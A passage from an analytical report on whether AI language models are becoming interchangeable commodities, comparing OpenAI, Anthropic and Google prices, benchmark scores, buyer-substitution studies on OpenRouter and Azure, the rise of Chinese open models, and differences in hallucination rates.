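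The differences between sellers are much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same in the top, $2 and $0.10 tiers, although Haiku costs five times as much for longer prompts, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The previous top models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also shared prices of $10 and $50, and both successors cost 20% less. The largest gap between sellers is at the top, where Google's most expensive models cost half as much as its rivals'.

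One would expect a commodity to have identical prices, since a seller who charged more would lose its customers. But companies that watch each other closely can settle on the same round numbers even if their products differ. Prices per token also don't show how many tokens a model uses. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models despite its higher price per token, because it needed fewer tokens. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* adds that customers can choose how much a model reasons, which greatly changes the bill.

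Changes in price are more informative, and the cheapest model has had the largest cuts. In July 2026 OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Luna for $1 per million input tokens, Terra for $2.50 and Sol for $5. By November the latest version of Luna cost 90% less, and the latest versions of Terra and Sol cost 60% less. The first big cuts came on July 30, when OpenAI reduced Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes these cuts to more efficient software and hardware. OpenAI did not cut Sol's price that day, though it had found savings there too. Passing on savings mainly to buyers of the cheaper models suggests that competition was strongest for those models. Nine days before the July cuts, Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported that sellers were now competing to offer the best model at the lowest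 price, as customers turned to cheaper open models.

### How the sellers describe their models

Anthropic describes its models almost entirely as tiers of price and capability. Its October *Models overview* recommends Opus 5.5 for most work, the more expensive Fable when Opus isn't capable enough, and Haiku for high volumes of simple tasks such as classification. All of the models accept text and images and can use tools.

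OpenAI describes three of its four models by intelligence, speed and price: Astra has the "highest intelligence", Sol comes close for less money, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. In July it called the fourth, Terra, a "balanced model for everyday work", but its description of GPT-6.1 Terra lists kinds of task, namely visual reasoning, precise computer use, and clear, natural writing. OpenAI suggests using it to match product photos to catalog entries or to compare technical drawings.

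This could be a task specialty, but only if Terra is better at these tasks than Sol or Astra. Terra probably isn't better at computer use, since OpenAI also describes Astra's performance there as state of the art. Writing is a better candidate, because OpenAI warns that Astra tends to format its answers heavily and repeat stock phrases, and it supplies prompts to correct this. A customer who wants plain prose might prefer Terra even if both models cost the same. But OpenAI gives no scores comparing their writing, and the list of tasks may only show where a cheap model is good enough.

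The prices of models sold for particular fields also mostly follow the tiers. OpenAI's legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as the ordinary one, and GPT-6 Rosalind, for the life sciences, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra. Google charges the same for Gemini 4 Neon Cyber as for Neon. The sellers might have charged more if these versions had taken a lot of extra training or were much better in their fields. OpenAI's cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, does cost twice as much as GPT-6 Astra, but that premium may reflect the cost of vetting customers or the extra permissions that come with the model.

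Some of the variation in price has nothing to do with ability. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $24 per million input tokens in its fastest mode, $8 at the standard rate, and $4.80 if the customer can wait up to eight hours, a fivefold range for one model. These are not price tiers as defined here, because the higher price buys only speed.

### Rival models at the same price

The most direct way to test whether models are interchangeable is to compare two that cost the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has test results for two such pairs. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have had the same price since December 1, when Google ended a half-price promotion. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both sold for $10 and $50.

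| Test | Opus 5.5 ($4) | Gemini 4 Carbon ($4) | Fable 5.1 ($10) | GPT-6 Astra ($10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 45.5% | 41.1% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 62.3% | 61.2% | 56.3% | 65.5% |
| Business workflows | 42.5% | 53.9% | 31.4% | 41.4% |
| Scientific research | 58.7% | 64.8% | 52.6% | 68.1% |
| Using a computer | 87.2% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Office work, scored by checklist | 61.2% | 61.8% | 61.5% | 52.0% |
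| Reading charts | 64.4% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 71.0% |

The two models in each pair are not interchangeable. Carbon is 11 points better than Opus at business workflows and 6 points worse at using a computer. GPT-6 Astra is 26 points better than Fable 5.1 at reading charts and almost 10 points worse at office work. The better model changes with the task while the price stays the same, which is evidence for task specialties.

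The gain from using both models is small, however. A customer whose work was spread evenly over the seven tests would average 62.4% with Carbon alone and 64.0% with the better model for each test. For the other pair, the average would rise from 60.0% with Astra alone to 62.0%. Anthropic also chose the tests. Carbon's first coding score comes from a medium effort setting and might have been higher with more reasoning.

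The office-work test also has an Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons of two models' work. Opus is rated 1800 and Carbon 1611, so Opus should win about three comparisons in four, although their checklist scores are almost level. Something the checklist misses, perhaps presentation or judgment, evidently makes a large difference. This difference is between models doing the same kind of work, so it fits neither price tiers nor task specialties very well.

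The table also shows that Anthropic's prices were temporarily out of line with its models' performance. In October, Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5, yet Opus scored higher on six of the seven tests and was only 0.3 points behind on the other. Fable 5.2, which cost twice as much as Opus, then beat it on all seven. Within one company's range, a higher price usually buys more ability, but in some months it doesn't.

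### Whether buyers respond to price

Buyers might still treat models as interchangeable if the differences didn't matter to them. The best data on buyers' choices come from OpenRouter, the marketplace whose automatic router did poorly in an earlier comparison. Most of its customers choose a model themselves, so the data record their own decisions.

Demirer and colleagues combined OpenRouter's public data on prices and usage through December 2025 with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They matched the models to an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. Among models with similar scores, prices differed by a factor of up to 100. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score. Yet closed models kept roughly 60 to 75% of usage for most of the year. If buyers regarded models with the same score as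 interchangeable, most would have chosen the cheaper ones. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers may be wary of open models because of privacy, support or brand.

Closed models' prices rarely change, which makes it harder to study how buyers respond to a price change. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at open models, which many companies host at different prices. They compared each host's daily usage with its price, controlling for the model, the date and lasting differences between hosts. When a host's price was 1% lower, its usage was about 1.1% higher. By that estimate, a host that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens, and its revenue would barely change.

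This response is surprisingly weak for hosts selling the same model. In a perfect commodity market, the cheapest host would take nearly all the business. Hosts do differ in speed, reliability and data policies, and customers may take longer than a day to react. Still, the result makes other evidence about loyalty harder to interpret, because if buyers are slow to switch between copies of one model, their reluctance to switch between Claude and Gemini doesn't show that the two have different strengths.

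The estimate also doesn't show how buyers choose between rival models. Google's price change on December 1 could help answer that. Before that, Carbon cost the same as Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, and now it costs twice as much. If the three are interchangeable, Carbon should lose most of its price-sensitive customers within weeks.

### What happens when a new model appears

Fradkin used new model releases to study substitution. If two models are close substitutes, the launch of one should reduce use of the other. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and other rivals hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, became more popular than any of its likely competitors without visibly taking customers from them.

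Buyers evidently treated successive versions of Sonnet as near substitutes for each other, but didn't treat rival models that way. That fits price tiers within a company and counts against commoditization across companies. It is weaker evidence for task specialties, because buyers might stay with one company even if its rivals' models were good at the same things. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that testing a new model may be expensive, or that developers may have built their applications around an old one.

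A comparison from spring 2025 has the same ambiguity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still the most used model in two popular coding applications, Cline and Roo Code. Fradkin wonders whether Claude had strengths that tests missed or worked better with particular tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for less than three weeks when the data ended, and Google limited its use at first, so some customers may not have switched yet.

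The later study includes a launch at an even lower price, xAI's August 2025 release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that was free for users of Roo Code. It gained a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, but use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, continued on its existing trend. Users apparently gave the free model new work instead of moving work from Claude. Because Grok was a fast, cheap model and Claude an expensive one, the episode is better evidence about how separate the tiers are than about competition within a tier.

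### Whether buyers use different models for different work

Many businesses now pay more than one AI company. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which draws on transactions by more than 70,000 businesses, found that 52% of those using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used. It concludes that companies tend to add providers rather than replace them.

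A firm that pays two companies may be using each for what it does best, but it may also be trying both or keeping one as a backup. The Azure records partly distinguish these cases because they show how much each firm used each model. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most of those firms, however, sent more than 90% of their usage to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting and had not settled on different models for different tasks. A substantial minority did use a second model for at least 15% of their work. Azure offered no Claude or Gemini models in this period, so its records may not show when a firm divided its work between rival companies.

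Usage by subject gives more support to task specialties. OpenRouter classifies a sample of requests into categories such as programming, law and translation, and Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in all of them. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. Translation scored nearly 8,000, while programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The market as a whole was much less concentrated than the categories within it.

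Suppose, as an extreme example of that pattern, that one model does all the programming, another does all the translation, and each category is half of total usage. The index is 10,000 in each category but 5,000 overall. If buyers instead chose at random among interchangeable models, the mix of models in each category would be similar to the mix in the whole market.

Price tiers can produce the same pattern if programmers buy expensive models and translators buy cheap ones, and this accounts for part of the pattern. In late 2025, the average model used for programming scored 0.51 on the ability index, compared with 0.32 for translation. But models with similar scores led in different categories, which tiers alone can't explain.

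Buyers didn't always pay more for work that seemed more important. Requests about search engine optimization (helping web pages rank higher in search results) went to models costing an average of $1.40 per million input tokens. The average for legal requests was $0.16, slightly less than for translation. Microsoft recommends its router's most expensive mode for legal review, but OpenRouter's customers mostly sent legal text to cheap models. Those customers tend to be app developers and startups, so law firms may well choose differently.

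### Cheap models from China

Chinese open models are the clearest test of whether low prices can win customers from established sellers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Chinese open models' share of weekly usage rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year. Open models of all origins reached about a third of usage by late 2025. But Demirer and colleagues, using OpenRouter's public pages, found that the open-model share rose from 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December.

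The market for open models also became more fragmented. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of it at the start, but by the end no model had more than a quarter. Aubakirova and colleagues take this to mean that users find value in a wider range of models. It could equally mean that the models are close substitutes and customers switch to whichever is newest or cheapest. Market shares alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

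By 2026 large American companies were using Chinese models too. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, and says companies adopt these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. It calls the practice a security risk and recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

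Companies that replace an American model with a cheaper Chinese one are treating the two as interchangeable, at least for some work. Yet the report also warns that removing the Chinese models later would take years, which would mean they are hard to replace once a company has built on them. Customization may be part of the reason, as with Cursor, which put a great deal of training into its Chinese base model. The chairs were arguing for restrictions and had reason to stress how hard removal would be, but a company that has tuned a model for its own work would have to repeat the tuning on a replacement.

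The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* uses a model to predict a split market, in which customers who gain little from AI take the cheap open model and those who gain a lot stay with premium ones. In the model, a premium seller does best by cutting prices for customers in the middle, who might otherwise leave. OpenAI's July price cuts were deepest for its cheapest model, which suggests it was also competing for more price-sensitive customers. In either case, commoditization would affect the lower tiers first.

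### How often models guess

Even models with the same price and similar general ability can differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

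*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The last three models now cost the same. Artificial Analysis tested them at somewhat different effort settings, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

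How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model like Opus answers 60% of a company's questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, so it gets 20% of the questions wrong. A model like Argon answers 55% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so it gets about 2% wrong. The second model is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 28% of the value of a correct one. A writer looking for ideas might therefore choose the first model, while a pharmacist checking doses might choose the second.

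These models are therefore not interchangeable, but the difference between them doesn't follow price tiers, because the most expensive of the four guesses most. It also isn't a specialty in a subject such as law or medicine, since a lawyer might want a model that guesses readily for brainstorming and one that rarely guesses for checking citations. A router that sorted requests only by subject or difficulty would miss this difference. It would also need information about how much harm a wrong answer could do, which the text of a request often doesn't reveal.
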